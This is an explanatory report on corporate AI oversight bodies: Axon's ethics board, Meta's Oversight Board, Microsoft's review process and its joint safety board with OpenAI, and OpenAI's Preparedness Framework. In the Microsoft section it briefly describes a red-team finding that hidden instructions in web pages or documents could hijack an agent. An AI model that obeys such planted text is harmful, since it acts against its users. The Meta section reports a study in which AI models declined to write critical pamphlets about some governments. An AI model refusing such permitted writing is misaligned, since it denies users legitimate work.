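The board had not yet explained its vote to Axon when a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones might sit in school ceilings until a remote operator launched them, guided by a network of cameras. The board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use, but had never evaluated that use or proposed safeguards for it. It had also warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

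Axon told the members shortly before announcing the plan publicly, and they objected. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). On 6 June he and eight others resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before. But they would not accept Axon rushing ahead with a different and much larger plan without consulting them as it had committed to do.

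Sources disagree about the size of the board. The members' statement has nine signatures and records a vote of 8 to 4, which implies twelve members, and Friedman and colleagues confirm that nine of twelve resigned. Schuett and colleagues give a total of eleven, which matches the 2019 board, while Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen. Since only eight members had voted against the pilot, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it. Opposition to any armed drone cannot have been that member's whole reason for leaving.

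Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation. In a statement that Police Magazine quoted, he called a Taser drone in schools "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date he had mentioned was not a launch schedule. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he also found it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that what Smith called public dialogue was "really just jumping over the head of the board".

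Smith's defence has some merit, since no school could yet buy the drone and the board itself had called for public debate. But the operating principles promised discussion while Axon was still considering a risky application, and the board had asked to be involved early because a design is easier to change before a company has committed to it. Announcing a plan publicly commits a company to some degree, even if its chief executive calls the plan an idea.

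### Whether resigning worked

The board may have had influence only until its advice conflicted with something Axon wanted to sell. In 2019, Axon agreed not to sell a product it wasn't building, but in 2022 it ignored a clear vote. Smith's personal attachment to the drone could explain the 2022 announcement as well as the hope of profit does. The drone was years from earning anything, and he had described one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. Either way, the board's advice carried the least weight when management had the strongest reasons to ignore it.

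The other reading is that resignation worked as a last form of escalation. Neither the board's vote nor the members' private objections stopped Axon, but the company paused within days of the announcement, when the members resigned. Friedman and colleagues write that it paused in light of the resignations. The timing supports this, but Axon was also facing wide public criticism. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director had sat on the board, thanked both the people who had complained on social media and the members who had resigned. The resignations gave the critics authoritative support from insiders and probably hastened the pause, but it is harder to say whether Axon would have paused without them.

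This form of pressure was unusually effective for two reasons. Nine people left together, so Axon could not present the dispute as one member's grievance. Smith had also already made the plan public, which freed the members to discuss it under their non-disclosure agreements. If Axon had quietly continued with the pilot they had voted against, the members could still have resigned, but they might not have been able to explain why.

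By resigning, the members also lost their access to Axon's plans and to Smith, and they could not resign again. They were now free to publish the report on Project ION, and did so in January 2023, but by then Smith was already trying to win over teachers and policymakers. Axon had also only paused the project, despite the title of the newsletter article, *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and not for sale.

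A charitable foundation that held Axon shares asked shareholders to vote for ending the drone work. In reply, Axon estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The estimate also concerns the use that the board had reviewed, in which police replace guns with Tasers, so it does not support the case for drones in schools.

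### The successor council

In September 2022 Axon introduced the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, a panel of academics and community leaders. It replaced both the ethics board and a separate community coalition that Axon had created at the board's urging. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year", whereas Axon had promised to bring the old board every AI application that might carry substantial ethical risk. One argument for the change is that the old board had found it could not properly vet everything Axon made. But when the number of reviews is limited, a company that chooses the products itself can leave out the most contentious ones.

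An Axon executive vice president leads the council, although Axon calls it independent. When The Markup checked in September 2023, the company's website had no reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and mentions of the old board and its reports appeared to be gone. Axon declined to make council members available for interview and did not directly answer when asked whether the council was advising on the drone.

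### The Edmonton trial

Face recognition came back in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), up to 50 officers would wear the cameras for the rest of the month. The software would run whenever a camera was actively recording, but the officers would get no alerts, and trained colleagues would check possible matches later. The Associated Press reported that the watch lists covered 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as being dangerous or likely to escape, and 724 people with serious warrants.

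Axon (2025) described the trial as early-stage field research and "not a launch". Smith said that Axon had continued laboratory research since 2019 and that the technology had become "significantly more accurate". Strictly speaking, he had kept his promise, because he had ruled out selling face matching on cameras only "at this time". A trial without alerts is also a fairly cautious way to find out how often the software is wrong.

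Still, Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The old board had made equal performance across races one of its two minimum conditions, so by Axon's own account the technology may still not meet it. The board had planned to revisit the question once the technology was good enough, but by then the board no longer existed. Neither the Associated Press report nor the police announcement mentions the successor council.

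Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was a good idea in principle, but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he objected that the company had simply "found an agency willing to go ahead". Local oversight was limited. The police submitted a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the day they announced the trial, and her office warned that it had not approved the test. The police said they only had to submit the assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The civilian commission that oversees the force had reviewed the plan in September and raised no objection because the trial would only collect data. By April 2026, the commission was still waiting for the police to report the results.

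## Meta's Oversight Board and its binding decisions

Axon's board could only advise, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to obey an outside board, though only on whether a particular post should stay up or come down. This Oversight Board has been working since 2020. It has never approved or blocked the release of an AI model, but it is the clearest working example of an outside body whose decisions bind a technology company.

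### The trust and the company

Facebook, now Meta, designed the Oversight Board's structure in 2019 so that Facebook would not directly employ or pay the board members who judged it. Meta gives money to a trust, which owns a limited liability company (LLC). The LLC contracts with the board's members, pays them and employs their staff. An amendment to the LLC's founding agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2023), describes the trust as a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries.

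In its bylaws, the Oversight Board (2025) says that Meta will fund the trust upfront for at least six years with irrevocable grants. Meta therefore can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. But it can decline to give more, and it bases that decision on the trust's reports about how well the board works.

Meta also selects the trustees, three to six individuals and one corporate trustee. The individual trustees help manage the company alongside the board's co-chairs and formally appoint the board's members, but they may not interfere in cases. Meta therefore chooses most of the people who supervise the board, though it does not supervise the board itself.

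Facebook chose the first members. It promised in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) that the board would take the lead in selecting later ones. Today a committee of members screens candidates, the full board votes on them, and the individual trustees accept or reject those it selects within 30 days. However, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024), Meta still had "an active role" in screening and selection.

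Members serve three-year terms, for a maximum of nine years. Schuett and colleagues cite a report that they earn six-figure salaries, far more than Axon paid its board members. The trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a ruling. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), the company gave the trust the power to remove members after people it consulted objected to Facebook holding it.

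Meta can rewrite some of the bylaws, including the rules on who may appeal, but only if the individual trustees consent. If a change to Meta's obligations would remove one of the board's existing powers, two-thirds of the board's members must also agree. The board is better protected than Google's committees, since Google can revise its safety framework alone.

### From an appeal to a ruling

Most potential cases start when a user disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post or to leave up a post the user reported. The user must first exhaust Meta's own appeals and then has 15 days to go to the board. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The board cannot review private messages or anything on WhatsApp.

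A committee of board members picks the cases, and a panel of five decides each one. At least one panellist comes from the region the post mainly affects. The panel receives the post, its history and Meta's reasons for its decision, and can consult outside experts. All five must vote. The whole board then reads the draft decision and can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, compared the board's work to judicial review in an interview with Lawfare. The board treats Meta's content rules somewhat like statutes and first checks whether a post breaks them. It also measures Meta's decision against international human rights law, which matters because Meta can't change that law.

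The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing the selection. Meta then has seven days to comply. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, and act on them if it has the technical and operational capacity.

### What binds Meta and what doesn't

Only the board's ruling on the post is binding, and Meta may refuse to carry it out if doing so could break the law. The board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules or how it enforces them. Meta must consider these and reply publicly within 60 days, but it can reject them.

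In 2023, the board ruled that Meta had to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a nonbinding recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta's latest count, in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), is that it had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by the end of 2025, with refusals counted as responses. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74% of them "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does".

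The 74% includes recommendations that Meta has started to implement but not finished, and ones it claims it was already following before the board made them. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* gives the figure as 75% "implemented", without saying that it includes these. The share of recommendations that made Meta do something new is probably well below either figure.

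These totals don't include rulings on posts, which are rare compared with appeals. In 2023, for example, the board received almost 400,000 appeals and issued about 50 decisions. It can directly correct only a tiny fraction of Meta's mistakes, so most of its potential influence comes from its recommendations, which Meta can reject.

### The rules on manipulated video

In February 2024 the board ruled on a video of President Biden that had been edited to make him appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. Meta had left it up. Its policy on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. The board agreed that the video did not break this rule but called the rule incoherent. It recommended that Meta cover other kinds of editing and label most manipulated content instead of removing it.

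That April, Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content and credited the board's advice. The advisory part of the decision thus helped change a policy for all of Meta's users, even though the binding part had simply left the video up. Meta was already planning to label AI-generated images, however, so the board may have broadened an existing plan.

Two rulings in September 2026 suggest that the new labels often fail. One concerned an AI-made deepfake video of a Scottish politician making a statement about refugees. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that the video had no label because its uploader had not disclosed that it was made with AI. Meta had left it up, partly because none of its trusted partners had flagged it. The board found that the video was hate speech and overturned Meta's decision, and Meta said it would take the video down.

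The other video was a manipulated interview with a Muslim activist who had been talking about menstrual health. Meta's systems had automatically closed both the complaint about it and the appeal. The board called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). It asked Meta to consider signs of AI manipulation when prioritizing reports. Meta had until mid-November to respond.

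### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. He argued that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". This was probably the largest change to Meta's content policy since the board began work. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta made the change without the board's input.

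Meta does not seem to have broken the board's rules by doing so. It had only reserved the right to ask the board for advice on policy, whereas Axon had promised to consult its board before launching a contentious product. Meta's board could review individual posts under the new rules and criticise the rules, but it could not stop Meta from adopting them.

A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the members to resign together, but the board continued its work. In April 2025 it rebuked Meta for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Resigning would have put more pressure on Meta at that moment, but the members would have given up their power to make binding decisions, which Axon's board never had. Later that year, the board agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes beyond the United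 States, where Meta had already replaced fact-checking with this crowdsourced system.

### Funding and the move towards AI

In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year to the board for the next three years. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the funding significantly that year, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases to the board. On 28 May the board announced another $13 million, which would keep it running through 2028. This is less than half the annual minimum Meta committed to in 2024, and it leaves funding after 2028 unsettled.

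The trust has therefore protected the board from sudden punishment but not from a slow loss of support. Even if Meta dislikes a ruling, the trustees can still pay for work that is already funded. But as the money runs down, the members know that their future depends on the company they are judging.

One option for the board is to work for other companies. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Meta would first have to approve changes to the board's legal documents, and GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* quotes Engadget as saying Meta had so far declined to move forward. No other company has publicly shown interest, although the board has described early talks with AI companies.

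In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study of ten AI models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The board asked the models to criticize various governments, for example by writing a critical pamphlet. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* reports that Anthropic's Claude would write one about President Trump or King Charles but not about Thailand's king or China's leader. The board made the requests from Australia, where the restrictive countries' speech laws don't apply. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the board has no formal way to make the companies change anything.

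In October the board followed this with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). So far, the board's binding power over AI covers only AI-generated posts on Meta's platforms, not the models that produce them.

### Whether the design would work for model releases

Some Oversight Board members think AI companies should copy the board. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for overseers who can make binding decisions, choose their own colleagues and rely on money that the company can't take back. They also want published decisions and standards that the company can't change for convenience. Their own board only partly meets the funding condition, because Meta can refuse the next grant even though it can't take back one it has already made.

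A company could probably fit a month-long board review into its model release schedule. The Oversight Board's expedited procedure takes at most 30 days, and is a better comparison than its standard procedure, which can take up to about six months from appeal to ruling. Half of that time is for selecting cases, and a board for model releases would have few enough to review them all. The company would have to give up some control over the timing, though. The Oversight Board can use the expedited procedure only if Meta requests it or consents.

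Even 30 days is too slow for some emergencies. In October 2026, Meta wrongly removed the accounts of activists from the "No Kings" movement on a weekend of planned nationwide protests. According to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta blamed a technical error and apologised. The board publicly asked why Meta had not fixed the error much sooner, but a ruling could not have come in time for the protests.

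Getting the evidence would be harder than meeting a deadline. A panel can largely judge a post by looking at it, but to judge a model it would need test results and details of the safeguards from the company, as well as people who can interpret them. Meta may refuse the board's requests for extra information on several grounds, including safety and legal privilege. Under a similar clause, an AI company could withhold the results of a test on biological weapons, even though the board might need them. The company would have reason to be cautious, because such results can be dangerous if they leak. A workable contract would probably have to list the documents the company must hand over and let only a few vetted board members see the most sensitive ones.

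The biggest difference is that the Oversight Board reviews decisions after Meta has made them. Meta's decision normally stands while a case is pending, so a wrong one can do damage for months, but Meta can usually restore or remove the post afterward. An AI company can likewise cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or undo an attack carried out with a model's help. For severe risks, an AI company's board would therefore have to approve a model before its release.

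Obeying a board would be much harder for an AI company if the board had to approve products before release. When Meta loses a case, it has to restore or delete a post and any copies it can find, which may be why it agreed to be bound. An AI company that loses could have to shelve a whole product, so it would be far more tempted to break the contract. The board would also have less basis for a refusal, because AI companies mostly write their own capability thresholds, while the Oversight Board can apply human rights law, a standard from outside Meta.

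An AI company could more easily copy other parts of the design. It could fund an outside board through a trust, protect its members from dismissal over their decisions, and promise a public reply to each recommendation within 60 days. It could also start with binding reviews of past conduct, such as whether an earlier release followed the company's safety policy. Such reviews would come too late to stop a dangerous model, but the board could order the company to repeat a skipped test or publish a withheld result.

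## Microsoft's review committees and its joint safety board with OpenAI

Microsoft has reviewed its riskier AI projects internally since 2017, and from 2021 it also shared a board with OpenAI that reviewed the most capable models before release. Microsoft says the internal reviews have led it to turn down some sales. The joint board became known mainly for a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran without the board's approval.

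### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's first standing AI ethics group was Aether, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. The company set it up in 2017 with senior staff from research, engineering and legal, and Microsoft AI researcher Eric Horvitz chaired it. Its working groups studied topics such as fairness, reliability and sensitive uses. Aether was advisory and made its recommendations to Microsoft's senior leaders.

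In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules and runs its reviews. The office has its own staff to process cases before their launch dates, because a committee of busy experts can advise on a few hard questions but can't handle hundreds of cases in time. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the office. Its rules, the Responsible AI Standard, apply to product teams across the company.

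The office looks most closely at "sensitive uses". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts a use as sensitive if the AI system's foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides who gets health care first would meet the first criterion, and cameras that could deter people from assembling in public would meet the third.

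### How a case moves through review

The process starts with the product team, which must notify the Office of Responsible AI if its system meets one of the criteria, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Product groups have "responsible AI champions", employees who help their colleagues apply the rules. For generative AI, staff also answer a few factual questions about the product, and a tool then sends them the requirements for the product's level of risk. This leaves less to the team's judgment, though the tool still relies on the team's answers.

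The office's Sensitive Uses team then works with the developers to identify risks and choose tests and safeguards. In Microsoft's earlier descriptions of the process, difficult cases went to a panel of specialists from across the company, and the hardest went to senior leaders. Their main forum is the Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The council's members are vice presidents from every part of the business. It holds quarterly oversight meetings, so the office and the product groups presumably settle most cases without it.

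Microsoft has a separate policy for its most capable models, called the Frontier Governance Framework, which it first published in February 2025. Staff assess a model's dangerous capabilities and make a recommendation, and executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy it. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a board committee on environmental, social and public policy. Microsoft says the reports are meant to give directors "visibility into progress", which is weaker than a power to approve releases.

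The office can therefore bind product teams, which have to follow company policy, but not Microsoft itself. No outsider has a vote at any stage, but Smith and Scott can stop a project if they both agree to.

### The numbers

The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's submissions involved agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) or similar forms of autonomy, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Health care and life sciences accounted for about 21% of these custom systems, and financial services for 10%. In the same year, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

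That is about nine sensitive-use cases and almost fifty of the more general reviews a week. At that rate, most reviews have to be fairly routine. Microsoft breaks the sensitive-use cases down by technology and industry but not by outcome, so readers can't tell how many the office refused, changed or approved as submitted. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a team that expects a refusal may drop its plan without submitting it.

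Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through a sensitive-use review because it acts for its users. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. One risk they identified was that hidden instructions in a web page or document could hijack the agent. The finished product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to rate individual employees. Microsoft doesn't explain which of these safeguards the reviewers added and which the developers had already planned, and DeepMind's account of the AlphaFold release had the same gap.

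Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own health records, also went through such a review. Microsoft opened it in May 2026 only to selected American adults. The company says it based the age limit on the people it had studied before the release, so the limit is not clear evidence that the office narrowed the launch.

### Sales that Microsoft refused

The clearest evidence that review changed Microsoft's decisions comes from a few cases its executives have described publicly. In 2018 Horvitz said that Aether's work had led the company to cut off "significant sales". In other cases, he said, Microsoft had written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using its technology for face recognition. He did not name the customers or give amounts.

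Smith gave specific examples in April 2019. A police agency in California had wanted to use face recognition in officers' cars and on their body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft refused because the software would have misidentified women and minorities more often, which might have led police to hold them for questioning. It also refused to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the research group Freedom House rated "not free". It did sell the technology to an American prison, where it judged that the use would be limited and might make the prison safer.

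Microsoft has cited the police case as a result of sensitive-use review. If that is right, the review cost the company a sale to a customer who was ready to buy. Axon's pledge on face recognition, made two months after Smith spoke, probably cost Axon less. Microsoft is the only source for the refusals and has not named the police agency or the country, so outsiders can't check how firm the orders were or whether Microsoft had other reasons to decline them.

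Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports a more general claim that Microsoft had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Other reviews have restricted a product without stopping it. After a sensitive-use review of Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice from recordings, Microsoft made customers apply for access, explain their purpose and get the speaker's consent.

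The review is weaker when a customer buys a general service and then finds a sensitive use for it. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated in response, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and in September cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper had information Microsoft lacked, partly because the company doesn't read its customers' data.

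### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, ran OpenAI's models on its own computers and built them into its own products. Either company could therefore release a model that the other considered unsafe.

The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review such releases first. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", meaning its later use in a product. The companies' teams prepared a file on the model's risks, their tests and safeguards and, where appropriate, the results of outside evaluations. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product that used one of these models.

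The joint board drew on both companies, but Microsoft didn't name its members or explain how they voted. Voting rules matter more on a joint board than on an ordinary one because they determine whether one company can block the other's releases. Either company could have done so if each had a veto, but not if a tie let the release go ahead. The companies also didn't publish the capability thresholds, so outsiders couldn't check which models needed approval.

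A commercial partner can be a useful reviewer because it understands the technology, has access to the model and also suffers reputational damage if something goes wrong. But Microsoft and OpenAI both earned money from new releases and were competing together against Google, so they would probably catch each other's mistakes more readily than they would question a launch they both wanted.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

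In June 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told The New York Times that Microsoft had broken the arrangement in 2022. He said Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the joint board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

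A Microsoft spokesman at first denied this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that it had run small tests that mixed ordinary Bing results with output from an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though the board had approved them later. The central claim is no longer in dispute, but the researcher's account of how the board found out and responded is secondhand.

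In February 2023, Microsoft had also been asked about its Indian tests, when Bing's chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was making news for disturbing conversations. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be true of 2020, but it did not indicate that a later test had used an early GPT-4.

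OpenAI's board of directors had no better information. In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that the independent directors learned of the test by chance, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a board meeting of about six hours and asked about the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been at the meeting and had not mentioned it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* gives the same account of his silence, but it seems to rely on Hagey's reporting and so adds little independent support.

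The test came up again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about GPT-4's release in India before the joint board had reviewed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the episode one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly remove Altman in November 2023. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI had a better approach to safety than xAI, Musk's AI company.

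In Microsoft's defence, the test was small, and there is no sign that it did serious harm. The board's later approval suggests that an earlier review might have allowed it. But a board reviewing a test that has already begun knows that a refusal would embarrass both companies, and it cannot undo what has already happened. Users in India were also using the model before the people responsible for judging its safety had done so.

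### Disputes over later approvals

Hagey describes a second problem from the same winter, when Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the board had approved only one. According to an investigation in The New Yorker in April 2026, the unapproved features included one that let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a safety board would have had good reason to examine this feature. These journalists' reports don't establish whether Altman meant to mislead the directors or had misunderstood what the board had approved.

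OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. Some of the evidence in the dispute over the model is sworn. Hagey had reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need to go to the joint board. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied saying this.

The jury heard Murati's own account in a video deposition in May 2026. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that she said Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. Tasha McCauley, another former director, named GPT-4 Turbo in her deposition and also said Altman had been dishonest about it. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports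 that jurors watched both McCauley's deposition and that of Toner, also a former director.

Murati is the better witness on this point because she was in the conversation and McCauley, as far as is known, was not. But Murati could testify directly only to what Altman told her. Her answer about his honesty was a belief, and he may have misunderstood the lawyers. Her testimony, as reported, also doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it was. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this to a governance expert named Schizer, who replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct. Schizer based his opinion on assumed facts and did not vouch for them.

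It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, because the companies did not disclose the thresholds that would decide this. One could argue that the board had already reviewed GPT-4 and that a cheaper version was not much more dangerous. But Turbo could take in far more text at once, and a lower price lets more people use a model. An executive who thought the model was exempt could still have asked the board to confirm it.

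The trial did not settle which models the joint board should have seen, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission and its turn towards profit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility when he took the stand. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

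### How a board gets passed over

An approval rule does little if the people who want to launch a model also decide whether the rule applies. The joint board could review only what the two companies brought to it, and when Microsoft didn't submit the Indian test, no missed deadline or empty file alerted the board. If the former researcher is right, the board learned of the test because users complained about the chatbot, and it might not have noticed a test of a better-behaved model. OpenAI's directors depended on Altman in the same way.

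Toner's request for paperwork suggests a simple remedy, which is for a board to regularly get a full list of releases and tests from the engineers who run the servers and compare it with its own list of approvals. The board could then find a mismatch even if no executive mentioned it. The companies could also have built their systems to keep a model above the threshold from running for outside users until the board approved it. That would probably have caught the Indian test, though someone would still have had to decide which models were above the threshold.

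The OpenAI employee who knew about the test raised it in a hallway. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. That helps Microsoft's staff, but an employee of either company who sees the other break a joint rule needs a way to report it to the joint board.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. The new terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 covered Microsoft's stake of about 27%, its rights to OpenAI's technology and its freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, but the announcement did not mention the joint board. Neither company seems to have announced the board's end. Microsoft still has its internal review process. It wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it had reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers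 use OpenAI's models. These reviews govern only what Microsoft offers its own customers, so OpenAI can release the same model through ChatGPT without one.

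## OpenAI's safety bodies and their formal powers

Besides the board it shared with Microsoft, OpenAI has two bodies of its own that review dangerous models. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of senior staff and advises the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of members of the board of directors and has had the power to halt a release since October 2025. The hardest test of the directors' power over the chief executive came before either body existed. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

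### From test results to a release

The SAG oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each category has a High and a Critical capability threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

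OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. They send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs further study, such as laboratory research or testing by outside experts. In making this decision, the SAG considers how reliable the tests are as well as the scores.

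If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The SAG then recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk, so the SAG only advises on releases. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can remove a member it finds too critical by not reappointing them.

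Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the SAG cannot "filibuster". An advisory group reasonably shouldn't be able to block an urgent decision by failing to meet, but the framework already has a fast track for emergencies, and leadership's power to proceed without the SAG is not limited to emergencies.

The SAG has more say over what needs a review. It approves the threat models behind the thresholds and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The framework also lists fine-tuning as a change that can require a new review. These rules would have helped in the earlier disputes over GPT-4's fine-tuning feature and GPT-4 Turbo if leadership had followed them.

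After leadership decides, the SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board of directors can reverse it or order a different course. However, the framework doesn't require leadership to wait for the directors, so a release goes ahead unless they intervene, whereas Google's framework makes approval a condition of release. The directors therefore need to hear about a contentious release early enough to stop it.

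Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could notice if leadership had overruled the SAG. OpenAI gives the public its reasons for releasing a model, but does not promise in the framework to publish the SAG's recommendation.

### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return. Under that version, leadership already had the final say and could act without the SAG, but the directors were to receive more information.

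| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of SAG members | leadership, in consultation with the board of directors | leadership |
| Information for the directors | monthly reports by default, and a copy of each case the SAG sends to leadership | "visibility into processes" for the SSC, which can require reports |
| Outside checks | independent audits of test results and safeguards | independent testing where OpenAI considers it warranted and it is available |
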